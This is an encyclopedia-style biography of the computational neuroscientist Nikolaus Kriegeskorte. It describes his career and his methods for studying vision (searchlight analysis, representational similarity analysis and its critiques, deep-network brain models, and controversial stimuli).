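# Nikolaus Kriegeskorte: career and scientific work

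## Education, posts, collaborators and present role

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte is a computational neuroscientist who studies how brains see. He is a professor of psychology and neuroscience at Columbia University in New York, and a principal investigator and director of cognitive imaging at its Zuckerman Mind Brain Behavior Institute. The institute's interview with him, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, gave these titles in August 2026. The biography on the Kriegeskorte Lab's website, *Nikolaus Kriegeskorte*, also lists an affiliation with Columbia's Department of Electrical Engineering.

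Other neuroscientists know him mainly for methods. Searchlight analysis tests whether the local pattern of brain activity at each position in the scanned volume carries information. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ, then compares these differences across brains, computer models or behaviour. More recently his group has worked with controversial stimuli, images chosen or made so that competing models of vision predict different responses. He has also campaigned for public review and rating of scientific papers in place of secret review before publication.

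### Cologne, Frankfurt and Maastricht

Kriegeskorte studied psychology and computer science at the University of Cologne from 1993 to 1998. According to the curriculum vitae in his doctoral thesis, *Functional magnetic resonance imaging of the human object-vision system* (2004), he also worked as a research assistant in 1996 and 1997, at the Max Planck Institute for Psychological Research in Munich and at the University of Konstanz. His 1998 MA thesis was on computational models of rotation-invariant object recognition, the ability to recognise an object whatever its orientation. He then worked mostly on measurement for about a decade before returning in earnest to models of that kind.

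In 1999 he began doctoral research under Rainer Goebel in Wolf Singer's neurophysiology department at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt. He continued under Goebel at Maastricht University from 2000 to 2003. Maastricht awarded the degree, and short biographies tend to mention only that university.

There he learned functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons become more active, nearby blood vessels deliver more oxygenated blood, and the scanner detects the increase. The signal is blurred in space and peaks about six seconds after the activity, but fMRI covers the whole brain of a healthy volunteer at once, without surgery or radioactive tracers. The scan takes readings from a regular grid of tens of thousands of small volumes, called voxels, each 1 to 5 millimetres wide at the time.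 The method was still new when Kriegeskorte took it up, since the blood-oxygen effect was first reported only in 1990. Most studies used it to find regions that became more active as a whole in one task than in another.

In his thesis acknowledgements, Kriegeskorte writes that Goebel taught him how to do empirical science and left him free to choose his problems, but still joined in at every level, including hands-on data analysis. Elia Formisano constantly discussed science with him and became the thesis's second supervisor. Bettina Sorger prepared experiments and analysed data with him, often through the night before a scan, and by his account argued with him a good deal. Peter Bandettini, an fMRI specialist at the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), supported the searchlight project from its early stages.

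### The thesis

Two of the thesis's four chapters present methods, and each method serves the experiment in the next chapter. Chapter 1 describes a way to reconstruct the folded surface of a person's cortex from an anatomical scan. Chapter 2 reports an experiment on recognising objects from motion alone. Chapter 3 introduces information-based brain mapping, now known as searchlight analysis. Chapter 4 applies it to the activity patterns that each of four photographs evokes, two of faces and two of houses.

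The first chapter concerns a geometric problem in mapping the cortex. The cortex is a folded sheet, and researchers like to unfold it by computer to display activity on a flat map. They first separate the white matter from the grey in the scan and wrap a mesh around the result. Noise and coarse sampling leave small false bridges between the two banks of a fold. Each bridge forms a ring, or "handle", which no real cortex has, and a single handle can badly distort the flattened map. One established procedure needed about half an hour of manual repair for each hemisphere. Another avoided handles by deforming a standard model to fit the brain, but this took a lot of computing time.

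In 2001, Kriegeskorte and Goebel published a method that grows a region outward from deep inside the white matter. It adds the voxels farthest from the surface first and never adds one that would close a ring. The resulting region is identical to the original object except for a small cut through the thinnest part of each handle. Running the same procedure on the space outside the object fills each hole instead of cutting the handle. For each handle, the program then keeps either the cut or the filling, whichever agrees better with the brightness of the original scan. Computing time rises in proportion to the number of voxels, and an ordinary workstation of the time could reconstruct both hemispheres in under 15 minutes. Kriegeskorte and Goebel checked the results by eye, against an expert's manual corrections, and by comparing reconstructions from separate scans of the same person.

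The second chapter is about vision. Textbooks divide the visual cortex into a ventral stream, which runs along the underside of the brain and recognises objects, and a dorsal stream, which runs upward and handles motion and location. Experiments with still photographs barely engage the dorsal stream, although in ordinary life objects usually move relative to the viewer. Kriegeskorte and his colleagues therefore showed people moving dots that defined a surface only through their motion. When the surface was a face, the fusiform face region, a ventral area that responds strongly to faces, became active. Activity in the motion-sensitive region of the dorsal stream also seemed to reflect the shape of the surface as well as the movement of the dots. Activity in this region and in part of the parietal lobe followed the motion of the implied object, even independently of the motion on the retina.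 Kriegeskorte concludes in the thesis that the dorsal stream's processing of motion can serve as the basis for recognition in the ventral stream. That is a reasonable interpretation, but fMRI is too slow to show the direction in which information passed between the regions.

Kriegeskorte defended the thesis in Maastricht on 14 October 2004, with Singer on the assessment committee. By then he had held one postdoctoral post in the United States and started another.

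### Minnesota and the National Institute of Mental Health

Kriegeskorte's first post, in 2003, was at the University of Minnesota's Center for Magnetic Resonance Research under Kamil Ugurbil, whose group was working on brain imaging at 7 tesla. Stronger magnets allow smaller voxels, which Kriegeskorte needed for the last chapter of his thesis. There he used scans at 3 and 7 tesla, with voxels of 1 to 2 millimetres, to look for detail that coarser imaging would have averaged away.

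In 2004 he joined Bandettini's group at NIMH in Bethesda, Maryland. He stayed until 2008, according to the group's staff record, NIMH's *Nicolaus Kriegeskorte*. Several of the papers listed there concern what researchers can conclude from an fMRI signal. One, from 2010, is about how a voxel samples the activity of the neurons inside and around it, and whether it simply averages the nearest ones or acts as a more complicated filter in space and time.

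Marieke Mur was a close collaborator in these years. She, Kriegeskorte and Bandettini wrote an introductory guide to reading information from activity patterns, published in 2009. When a brain region's response fades as a face is repeated and recovers when the face changes, researchers often infer that its neurons tell the two faces apart. Mur and Kriegeskorte's 2010 study of faces found such recoveries outside the face-processing system too, so the inference may not always hold. Mur continued to work with him long afterwards, including on comparisons between neural networks and the human visual system.

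### Cambridge, 2009 to 2017

Kriegeskorte moved to England in 2009 as a programme leader at the Medical Research Council's Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, his first long-term position with his own research team. The team aimed to explain how the visual system transforms an image in stages to recognise an object, and how that process varies between people. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Object vision and population code representation*, they combined high-resolution fMRI with pattern analysis and studied healthy volunteers and some clinical groups, starting with autism. The team included the doctoral students Hamed Nili, Alexander Walther and Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi, and the postdoctoral researchers Ian Charest, Arjen Alink and Johan Carlin.

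Much of this work had European funding. In October 2010, the European Research Council listed him among the winners of that year's Starting Grants in the life sciences. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the grant was meant to connect computational theories of the brain with large recordings of brain activity, and findings in monkeys with findings in people. The plan was to use RSA for both and to give other laboratories a free software toolbox for it.

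Kriegeskorte began working with deep neural networks in Cambridge. These are computer models made of layers of simple units, in which each layer passes signals to the next through connections whose strengths are learned from data. In a network trained on photographs, some units in the early layers respond to edges at particular angles, and units in later layers combine those responses to detect more complex shapes. He and Khaligh-Razavi compared such networks, and many older models of vision, with activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual region involved in recognising objects and faces. The grant's final report, CORDIS's *Visual object population codes relating human brains to nonhuman and computational models*, calls deep convolutional networks "by far the best current computational model" of object recognition in primates. The report is the project's summary of its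 own results, and "best" means best among the models then available.

Tim Kietzmann came to Cambridge after his doctorate to work with Kriegeskorte, and is now professor of machine learning at Osnabrück University, according to The Transmitter's *Tim Kietzmann*. They later developed a set of training images closer to what people encounter in daily life, which produced networks that better matched human vision. In the same period, Kriegeskorte worked on the statistics of activity patterns with Jörn Diedrichsen, a neuroscientist who studies the control of movement. In 2017 the two published a common mathematical framework for RSA and two other methods of testing models against brain data.

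In 2015 Maria Wimber and Michael Anderson, with Alink, Charest and Kriegeskorte, applied the Cambridge methods outside vision, using activity patterns to study forgetting. They found that recalling one memory suppresses the cortical patterns of competing memories.

### Columbia and a new conference

In 2017 Kriegeskorte moved to Columbia. He told Martineau (2017), in *Q&A with Nikolaus Kriegeskorte*, that the Zuckerman Institute was "irresistible" because it was strong in both experimental and theoretical neuroscience, which his own work tries to link. He hoped his colleagues there would challenge him.

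His arrival coincided with the first meeting of Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN), an annual conference that he helped to found. The neuroscientists Tom Naselaris and Kendrick Kay had proposed it to him about two years earlier and, he told Martineau, convinced him in a few minutes. They complained that three groups of researchers were working on intelligence without talking to each other enough. Cognitive scientists break intelligent behaviour into simpler components, computational neuroscientists ask how neurons could carry those components out, and AI researchers build machines that behave intelligently. Kriegeskorte thought that modelling the brain's more complex abilities required all three.

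The meeting ran at Columbia from 6 to 8 September 2017. Naselaris opened it with a talk titled "Why are we meeting?", and the first session had a speaker from each field: Josh Tenenbaum for cognitive science, Nicole Rust for computational neuroscience, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, for artificial intelligence. *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience*, a retrospective by nine organisers including Naselaris and Bassett, reported considerable enthusiasm but also significant obstacles to bringing the communities together. The conference became an annual event, as Kriegeskorte had hoped. Its ninth edition, at New York University in August 2026, included a session called *Back2NY Event* on how the community had developed since the first meeting.

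At Columbia his group, also called the Visual Inference Lab, increasingly studied how to tell good models of the brain from bad ones. Tal Golan, a postdoctoral researcher, led the work on controversial stimuli, beginning with Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte's *Controversial stimuli* (2020). Heiko Schütt, also a postdoctoral researcher, developed statistical methods for deciding whether one model's representations match the brain's better than another's, and whether the result would hold for new people and new images. Golan has since moved to Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and Schütt to the University of Luxembourg. Both continued to collaborate with Kriegeskorte, and the three published a review on making models disagree in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* on 28 August 2026.

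JohnMark Taylor, another member of the laboratory, wrote TorchLens, a software package for extracting and displaying the activity inside a neural network. Hossein Adeli, also a member, built a model that took second place in the 2023 Algonauts challenge, a competition to predict people's fMRI responses to natural scenes.

### Grants and current affiliations

Apart from the European grant, Kriegeskorte's best-documented award is from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). He won it through the agency's BRAIN Initiative with Winrich Freiwald of Rockefeller University, as Zhuravleva and Uhimov (2022) announced in the Zuckerman Institute's funding bulletin, *ZI Friday Funding Monthly Digest*. The project studies how primates recognise faces, using artificial images designed to distinguish between competing models. Both awards are competitive research grants.

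His laboratory has since announced two more grants. One, from the NIH BRAIN Initiative, supports work with the Wei Lab at the University of Texas on evaluating models of the brain with recordings of neural activity (Kriegeskorte Lab, *New Grant from NIH Brain Initiative*, 2025). The other, from Meta, will pay for detailed 7-tesla fMRI measurements in humans, in collaboration with Western University in Canada and the University of Glasgow (Kriegeskorte Lab, *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project*, 2026). The measurements are meant to improve computational models of vision. Ugurbil's group was working at the same field strength when Kriegeskorte arrived in Minnesota in 2003.

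Glasgow also lists him as a visiting professor in its School of Psychology and Neuroscience. At Columbia he belongs to the Alan Kanzer Center for Cognition and Reasoning, which opened in 2025 with a donation from Alan Kanzer, a Columbia alumnus. Daphna Shohamy, who helped organise the first CCN meeting, directs the centre. It studies cognition in general, from perception and memory to language and decision-making, and involves philosophers, historians and musicians as well as neuroscientists. Functional brain imaging is one of its core platforms, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Alan Kanzer Center for Cognition and Reasoning*.

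## Measuring what brain activity patterns represent

A brain region can respond to two stimuli with the same average strength but different patterns of activity. Suppose a region of four voxels responds to one face with the values 3, 1, 3, 1 and to another with 1, 3, 1, 3. The average is 2 for both faces, so only the pattern shows which face the person was looking at. Kriegeskorte's early work is based on this distinction between a region's overall activation and the information in its pattern.

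In *Analyzing for information, not activation, to exploit high-resolution fMRI* (2007), Kriegeskorte and Bandettini simulated a region of 113 voxels under two conditions. The region's average response hardly differed between the conditions, and no single voxel showed a significant difference. A test of all the voxels together detected a significant difference (p < 0.05), because differences too small to detect in single voxels can add up across many.

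Standard analyses removed this detail by smoothing the data, replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, usually with a filter 4 to 8 millimetres wide. Smoothing reduces noise and makes it easier to combine data from different people, but it also cancels out the responses of neighbouring voxels with opposite preferences.

Blood vessels blur and displace the fMRI signal, but its fine detail can still be informative. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini discuss an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on the primary visual cortex, where stripes of tissue 0.5 to 1 millimetre wide respond mainly to one eye or the other. The stripes were invisible in the scans for either eye alone, but the two scans differed reliably, and subtracting one from the other revealed the stripes. A consistent difference between distorted images still implies a difference in the underlying neural activity,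 which is all the method requires. However, a positive result reveals little about what individual neurons are doing.

### Searchlight analysis

Earlier pattern studies had examined regions that the researchers picked in advance. Kriegeskorte, Goebel and Bandettini wanted to find informative regions without knowing where to look, and in 2006 they published searchlight analysis. For two stimuli it works like this:

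1. The researcher estimates how strongly each voxel responds to each stimulus, using unsmoothed data.
2. The program takes a small sphere of voxels around one voxel. With a radius of 3 millimetres and voxels 2 millimetres wide, the sphere holds 19 voxels.
3. It computes how far apart the sphere's two activity patterns are. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance D, where D² = (a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b). Here a and b are the two patterns, and Σ is a table of how much each voxel's noise varies and how far the voxels' noise varies together. A difference in a quiet voxel therefore counts for more than an equal difference in a noisy one.
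4. It records the result at the central voxel, moves the sphere to the next voxel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole volume.
5. To find out which values exceed chance, the researcher shuffles the stimulus labels of the trials many times and recomputes the map each time. For a group, the researcher first aligns the individual maps to a standard brain and averages them.

The last step averages only the amount of information at each place, so the patterns themselves can be unique to each person. A high value at a voxel means that its neighbourhood carries information, though the voxel alone may not.

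Kriegeskorte and Bandettini also describe a shortcut. The analyst computes a t value for each voxel by dividing the difference between the two responses by its standard error, squares the t values, and only then smooths the map. Averaging the squares over a sphere amounts to a searchlight analysis with ordinary straight-line distance. In the four-voxel example, the differences between the faces are 2, −2, 2 and −2. They average 0, so smoothing first would erase them, but their squares average 4.

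Before relying on the method, Kriegeskorte tested it in an early simulation by hiding disc-shaped random patterns in noise. With noise ten times as strong as the signal, testing voxels one by one did no better than chance, while a searchlight of 121 voxels could still locate the discs. MRC CBU's *Searchlight mapping reveals brain regions whose activity patterns carry particular information* summarises further simulations, in which a radius of 4 or 5 millimetres worked best and smoothing made every technique worse. The early test favoured the searchlight somewhat, since random patterns have almost no average effect for a conventional analysis to find. The method can also miss a code spread thinly over distant parts of the brain, because the code would not fit inside any one sphere.

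### Telling two faces apart

In *Individual faces elicit distinct response patterns in human anterior temporal cortex*, Kriegeskorte, Formisano and colleagues (2007) asked whether fMRI can distinguish the patterns that two particular faces evoke, a question from the last chapter of Kriegeskorte's thesis. Previous studies had averaged the responses to many images of the same kind, so it was unclear whether the average pattern ever occurs when a person looks at a single picture.

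Eleven people in a 3-tesla scanner repeatedly viewed four greyscale photographs: a woman's face, a man's face, a traditional house and a modern building. Each presentation lasted 400 milliseconds, and presentations began at least 3 seconds apart. The faces had the same size, view and lighting, and all four images had the same distribution of brightness. About 12% of the presentations were subtly distorted versions. Participants had to report these, which kept them attentive, and they caught about two-thirds of them.

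Each participant did the experiment twice. The researchers used one run to choose the voxels and their weights, and the other to test for a difference, which avoided circular analysis.

The fusiform face area responded much more strongly to faces than to houses, as expected. Its activity pattern did not differ significantly between the two faces, either in any one participant or in the group. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found the same result when they varied the size of the region from 10 to 4,000 voxels and searched the cortex around it. In the right anterior temporal cortex, towards the front of the temporal lobe, the patterns for the two faces did differ (p < 0.01) once the analysis included more than about 200 voxels. The left side showed no such effect. A searchlight map of the scanned part of the brain showed one cluster, also in the right anterior temporal cortex, and a few isolated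 voxels elsewhere.

Activity in the early visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges, distinguished every pair of images except the two faces. The face photographs were evidently well matched, so crude visual differences are unlikely to explain the anterior temporal result.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest that the fusiform face area detects a face and then engages the anterior region to identify it. They think it unlikely that the fusiform area lacks information about identity. Each voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons over several seconds, so the scanner could miss a finer code. Damage near the fusiform area also often leaves people unable to recognise individual faces.

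The study used only one male and one female face, so the anterior region's responses may have reflected sex, or some other difference between the photographs, instead of identity. The main group test was a fixed-effects analysis, which supports conclusions about these 11 people but not about people in general. The study showed that fMRI could detect a difference between two very similar images, but two faces are too few to determine which properties of a face the region represents.

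### Representational similarity analysis

Comparing two stimuli gives one number for each place in the brain. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed a way to handle many stimuli at once. They wanted to connect brain measurements, behavioural measurements and computational models, but nobody knows which units in a model correspond to which voxels in a scan or neurons in an electrode recording.

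RSA begins with the activity patterns that two stimuli, i and j, evoke in the same region. The researcher computes the Pearson correlation r between the two patterns across all the voxels. The usual measure of dissimilarity is then

d(i, j) = 1 − r(i, j).

The result is 0 if the two patterns rise and fall together exactly, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are exact opposites. The two faces in the four-voxel example have a correlation of −1 and so a dissimilarity of 2, although the region's average response is the same for both. Since order does not matter, n stimuli give n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The dissimilarity matrix is a square table of these values, with a row and a column for each stimulus and zeros on the diagonal.

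The rows and columns stand for stimuli, so a table from a few hundred voxels has the same shape as one from thousands of neurons or model units, provided that the stimuli were the same. Researchers can then correlate the entries of two such tables without matching any voxel to any neuron. Behavioural data can also go in such a table. According to an outline by MRC CBU, Kriegeskorte's former unit in Cambridge, the entries can come from people's judgements of dissimilarity, from how often they confuse two stimuli, or from their reaction times.

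Two faces and a house make 3 × 2 / 2 = 3 pairs. Suppose that a brain region and two models give these dissimilarities:

| Pair | Brain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1, face 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Face 1, house | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Face 2, house | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Model A's values are all lower than the brain's, but they come in the same order. In both, the two faces are the most alike, and face 1 and the house are the least alike. A rank correlation compares only the order, so the correlation between model A and the brain is 1. Model B has the reverse order, so its rank correlation with the brain is −1. Ranks are often the safer choice, because there is little reason to expect a model's dissimilarities to be proportional to those from a noisy scanner.

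Three pairs are far too few for a test, because they have only six possible orders and a model with random values would match the brain's order one time in six. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of stimuli, and 92 stimuli give 4,186 pairs. These pairs are not independent, since each stimulus appears in 91 of them. Researchers therefore test the match by shuffling the stimulus labels, which keeps the structure of each table intact.

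The idea behind RSA is older than brain scanning. In 1970, the psychologist Roger Shepard, writing with Susan Chipman, called it second-order isomorphism. Objects that are alike should have mental representations that are alike, though the representation of a square need not itself be square. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) credit this work in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, along with Shimon Edelman, who with colleagues first applied similarity analysis to fMRI patterns in 1998. Several other groups had also compared brain activity or models in related ways before RSA was named.

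### Comparing humans and monkeys

In the study of humans and monkeys, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used RSA because they could not match the activity patterns directly. The two species have different brains, and the monkey data came from electrodes while the human data came from fMRI. The study used 92 colour images of isolated objects, including faces, bodies, animals, natural objects and artificial ones.

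The monkey data came from an earlier experiment by Roozbeh Kiani and colleagues. Two monkeys had viewed the images in rapid succession, 105 milliseconds each, while electrodes recorded a total of 674 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, one at a time. Four people then saw the same images for 300 milliseconds each in a 3-tesla scanner. For each person, the researchers analyzed the 316 inferior temporal voxels that had responded most strongly to objects in separate scans. They did not select voxels or neurons to improve the match between species, and they treated every image as its own condition instead of grouping the images in advance.

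Across all pairs of images, the human and monkey dissimilarities correlated at 0.49 (p < 0.0001). In both species, the activity patterns divided mainly between animate and inanimate objects, and faces and bodies formed separate clusters within the animate group. In human inferior temporal cortex, pairs that crossed the animate–inanimate boundary ranked on average 36 percentile points higher in dissimilarity than pairs on the same side of it. In early visual cortex, the gap was at most 7 points.

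Kriegeskorte and colleagues repeated the analysis within categories to check whether a shared division into categories could explain the whole correlation. They found correlations of 0.51 among animate objects and 0.20 among inanimate ones. The correlations within the 12 human faces (−0.05) and the 12 animal faces (0.12) were not significant. Such small sets give weak tests, but each species may also represent the faces of its own kind differently.

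A correlation of 0.49 means that each table accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. That is a lot for such different measurements, and noise in both must have lowered it. But it does not show that the two species represent objects identically.

To check whether the images within each category simply looked alike, the researchers tested simple models based on colours, silhouettes, edge filters and other features. None reproduced the category clusters. In a follow-up study, *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) found that people tend to judge two objects as similar when the objects evoke similar patterns in human inferior temporal cortex. Activity there predicted the judgements better than early visual cortex or the models they tested, which links the patterns to what people perceive.

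### What a match can prove

The 2008 study suggested that the two species may share a common code. Critics of RSA object that different mechanisms can produce similar dissimilarity matrices. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, using two artificial systems whose workings they know completely.

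Each object in their demonstration is a point on a plane whose two axes are features of the object. One system compares objects by the distance between their points, and the other only by the angle between them, as seen from the origin. In a set of birds and bicycles, the points that are far apart also happen to lie at a wide angle, so the two systems produce strongly correlated tables. Dujmović and colleagues call this the mimic effect. When they switch to dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle no longer go together, so the correlation is low even though neither system has changed. The researchers call this dependence on the choice of stimuli the modulation effect.

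Such coincidences are common in real photographs. One system might sort objects by outline and another by texture, yet both could group animals separately from tools. Dujmović and colleagues argue, partly from existing recordings of human and monkey cortex, that the category hierarchies in common image sets make misleadingly high scores likely in practice. The 2008 image set had such a hierarchy. The correlations found within its categories make the match harder to dismiss, but they don't rule out coincidences there.

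In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) directly changed the internal organisation of small neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They gave some of the networks an extra training objective that pushed units to specialise in particular digits. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate. Measured against the ordinary networks, the RSA score was 0.961 for the specialised networks and 0.958 for the ordinary ones, not a significant difference. A measure of how the units' response profiles are organised fell from 0.958 in the ordinary networks to 0.502 in the specialised ones. The specialised networks were also slightly worse at recognising blurred images, so the reorganisation affected behaviour too.

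This result follows partly from the design of RSA. RSA can compare neurons with voxels because it discards the identity of individual units, and a method that discards this information cannot also show how the representation is divided among the units. Bertram and colleagues accept that their results limit the conclusions such measures can support but do not invalidate the measures. They recommend adding a comparison of how the units are organised.

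Other critics focus on choices within the method. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that which mechanisms count as shared depends on the measure of similarity, and that nothing settles which of those mechanisms matters for recognising objects. RSA also mostly registers the features that dominate activity in trained networks, although others matter just as much to behaviour. Two systems can therefore get a low score even when they carry the same information, because they weight it differently. Ramirez (2026), in *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*, rejects RSA as a principled way to combine evidence across species and measurement techniques.

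In 2008, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare early visual cortex with inferior temporal cortex. They warned that a correlation between two regions' dissimilarity matrices does not imply that the regions are anatomically connected or that one influences the other. They described a dissimilarity matrix as showing which distinctions a region emphasises, which is a more modest claim than saying how the region computes them. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) add the stricter condition that, for a pattern to count as a representation, neurons further along must use its information in a way that contributes to behaviour. Finding the information does not establish this, so they propose testing it by altering the activity and observing the effect on behaviour.

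He was less careful in a later review, quoted by Dujmović and colleagues, where he wrote that neural networks learn internal representations "highly similar" to those in primate inferior temporal cortex. They allow that many researchers use such phrases as shorthand for similar dissimilarities, but they are right that a reader could easily take the phrase to mean a similar mechanism. The 2008 result still shows which objects the two species' brains treat as alike, but it leaves open whether they do so by the same means.

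Some of the weaknesses are statistical and can be partly remedied with a free Python toolbox for RSA, which now offers better distance measures and tests for comparing models. Coincidences in the stimuli need a different remedy, because a more precise correlation would still reflect them. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, urge researchers to manipulate their images in ways motivated by theory. Kriegeskorte's group was already doing something similar with controversial stimuli.

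## Neural networks as testable theories of the brain

A dissimilarity matrix shows how a brain region groups images, but not how the brain gets from the image on the retina to that grouping. Since the mid-2010s, Kriegeskorte has argued that a theory of this process should be a neural network that can perform the task itself. A verbal theory, for example that people recognise objects by their parts, doesn't specify what counts as a part or how the brain finds it in a photograph. Someone building a network has to specify such details before it will run. The network then gives a definite response to any image, including those no experiment has used.

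A model must perform the task, but it should also predict patterns of neuronal activity, the mistakes people make and the problems that take them longer to solve, as Kriegeskorte told Martineau in 2017. He wanted his models "not only to shine, but also to stumble and fail" as human brains do. For his purposes, a network that lacks a human error is a worse theory, even though an engineer would want to remove that error from a system.

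*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023), which Kriegeskorte co-wrote, lists four choices that define a network: its architecture, the data it learns from, the objective that training optimises, and the rule that adjusts its connections. Researchers can vary one of these, hold the others fixed, and see whether the network becomes more like the brain.

### The 2014 comparison

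In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) used RSA to compare 37 model representations with human and monkey inferior temporal cortex. Twenty-seven came from older models, some of which used hand-designed features while others imitated the stages of the visual cortex. Most of the rest were the eight layers of a deep network that Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had trained in 2012 on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The brain data came from the 2008 study of humans and monkeys, plus four images that only the humans had seen, for a total of 96 images.

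The score was Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub>, the share of pairs of dissimilarities that are in the same order in two matrices, minus the share that are in opposite orders. The noise ceiling estimates the score a perfect model would reach with data this noisy.

| Representation | Match with human inferior temporal cortex |
|---|---|
| Best single older model | 0.14 |
| All 27 older models combined | 0.17 |
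| Deep network, layer 1 | 0.03 |
| Deep network, layer 7 | 0.24 |
| Deep network, recombined to fit the brain | 0.38 |
| Noise ceiling (lower and upper estimates) | 0.26–0.48 |

The older models grouped human faces together, which is unsurprising because the photographs looked alike. Unlike the brain, they did not group human faces with animal faces or clearly separate animate from inanimate objects. Layer 7 of the deep network matched the brain's groupings more closely, but not fully.

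For the recombined version, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte trained three simple classifiers on 884 other images to pick out animate objects, faces and bodies. They then weighted these classifiers and the network's eight layers to match the human data, fitting the weights on 88 images at a time and testing on the remaining eight. The same procedure did not help the older models, which scored 0.13, so the deep network evidently had useful features that they lacked.

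Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that a model probably needs training on many labelled images to explain this region. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the labels, because the deep network also had a different architecture from the others and was trained on far more images. They also wrote that the recombined network "fully explains" the data, which means only that it reached the noise ceiling for four people, who supplied the data for both fitting and testing.

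### When every network fits

Storrs, Kietzmann, Kriegeskorte and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (2021). They compared nine networks, with 8 to 201 layers, against fMRI data from 24 people who had viewed 62 images. This time they tested the fitted networks on new people as well as new images.

Fitting can correct for a network having the right features in the wrong proportions. For example, two networks might both detect edges at every angle, but one might use most of its units for vertical edges. The networks would then differ in which images they represent as similar, although changing the weights of their features could remove the difference. Storrs and colleagues reduced each layer to 100 main dimensions, weighted these to match the brain data, and then weighted the layers.

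Untrained networks explained about 12% of the variance that a model could explain given the noise. Training on object recognition raised this to about 20%, and fitting the trained networks raised it to 48%. After fitting, the networks differed from one another no more than the people did. Neither the number of layers nor accuracy at recognising objects predicted how well a network matched the brain.

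Storrs and colleagues infer that the design all nine networks share, in which an image passes through many layers of local filters, matters more than their differences. That may be right, but the result poses a problem for researchers who want to use such networks as competing theories. The 62 images may not have been the kind that bring out differences between the networks, or the fitting may have hidden real differences.

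Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, investigated the second possibility with simulations where they knew the right answer. They began with 20 networks and 4.5 million human judgements from an experiment in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. They fitted each network to these judgements with a linear transformation, which replaces the network's features with weighted mixtures of those features. For a network with 1,000 features, the full transformation has a million adjustable weights.

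They then treated one fitted network as the truth, used it to generate artificial answers with as much randomness as people show, and fitted all 20 networks to these answers from scratch. The network that had generated the answers should have predicted them best, but it did so in fewer than 80% of the simulations, even with millions of answers to learn from. That is still far better than the 5% expected from guessing, but the errors were systematic, and some networks tended to win on data that others had generated.

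The simulations always included the true model among the candidates, which made the task easier than it is with human data, where the true model is almost certainly missing. Avitan and Golan's error rate does not apply to the 2021 study, because they studied judgements rather than brain scans and used a more flexible transformation than that study's fitting. But they show that the wrong model can fit better than the true one, and that collecting more data of the same kind may not help.

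### Making the models disagree

Controversial stimuli address the problem through the choice of images. Two good digit-recognition networks will agree on nearly every ordinary handwritten digit, so showing people more digits reveals little about which network is more like them. Golan and colleagues instead made images on which the networks disagree:

1. Choose two models, A and B, and two labels, such as 3 and 7.
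2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Calculate how strongly the models disagree, using the score c = min{p<sub>A</sub>(3), 1 − p<sub>A</sub>(7), p<sub>B</sub>(7), 1 − p<sub>B</sub>(3)}. Here p<sub>A</sub>(3) is the probability that model A assigns to the image containing a 3. The score is high only if A is confident of a 3 and not a 7, and B is confident of a 7 and not a 3.
4. Work out how a small change to each pixel would affect c, and adjust the image in the direction that raises it. Repeat until c stops rising, and keep the image if c is at least 0.75.
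5. Ask people which digits they see.

Suppose A gives the 3 a probability of 0.95 and the 7 a probability of 0.02, while B gives the 7 a probability of 0.90 and the 3 a probability of 0.10. The four terms are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.90, so c is 0.90. If people see a 3, that is evidence against B, and if they see a 7, it is evidence against A. If they see neither, both models are wrong.

Controversial stimuli are related to adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Making an adversarial example requires an assumption about the right answer, usually that a tiny alteration has not changed it. A controversial stimulus doesn't require this assumption, because the two models disagree about it and cannot both be right.

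### Discriminative and generative recognition

Golan and colleagues used the method to compare two ideas about recognition. A discriminative model learns to go directly from an image to a label, using whatever features separate the categories. A generative model learns what images of each category look like and asks which category would best account for the image in front of it. In symbols, it estimates p(image | label) and applies Bayes' rule:

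p(label | image) = p(image | label) × p(label) / p(image).

In 2026, Kriegeskorte used handwritten digits to explain the difference between discriminative and generative systems to the Zuckerman Institute. A discriminative system might identify a 7 by its sharp angle, diagonal line and horizontal line. A generative system has a fuller model of a digit that covers the different curves and line thicknesses people use when writing it.

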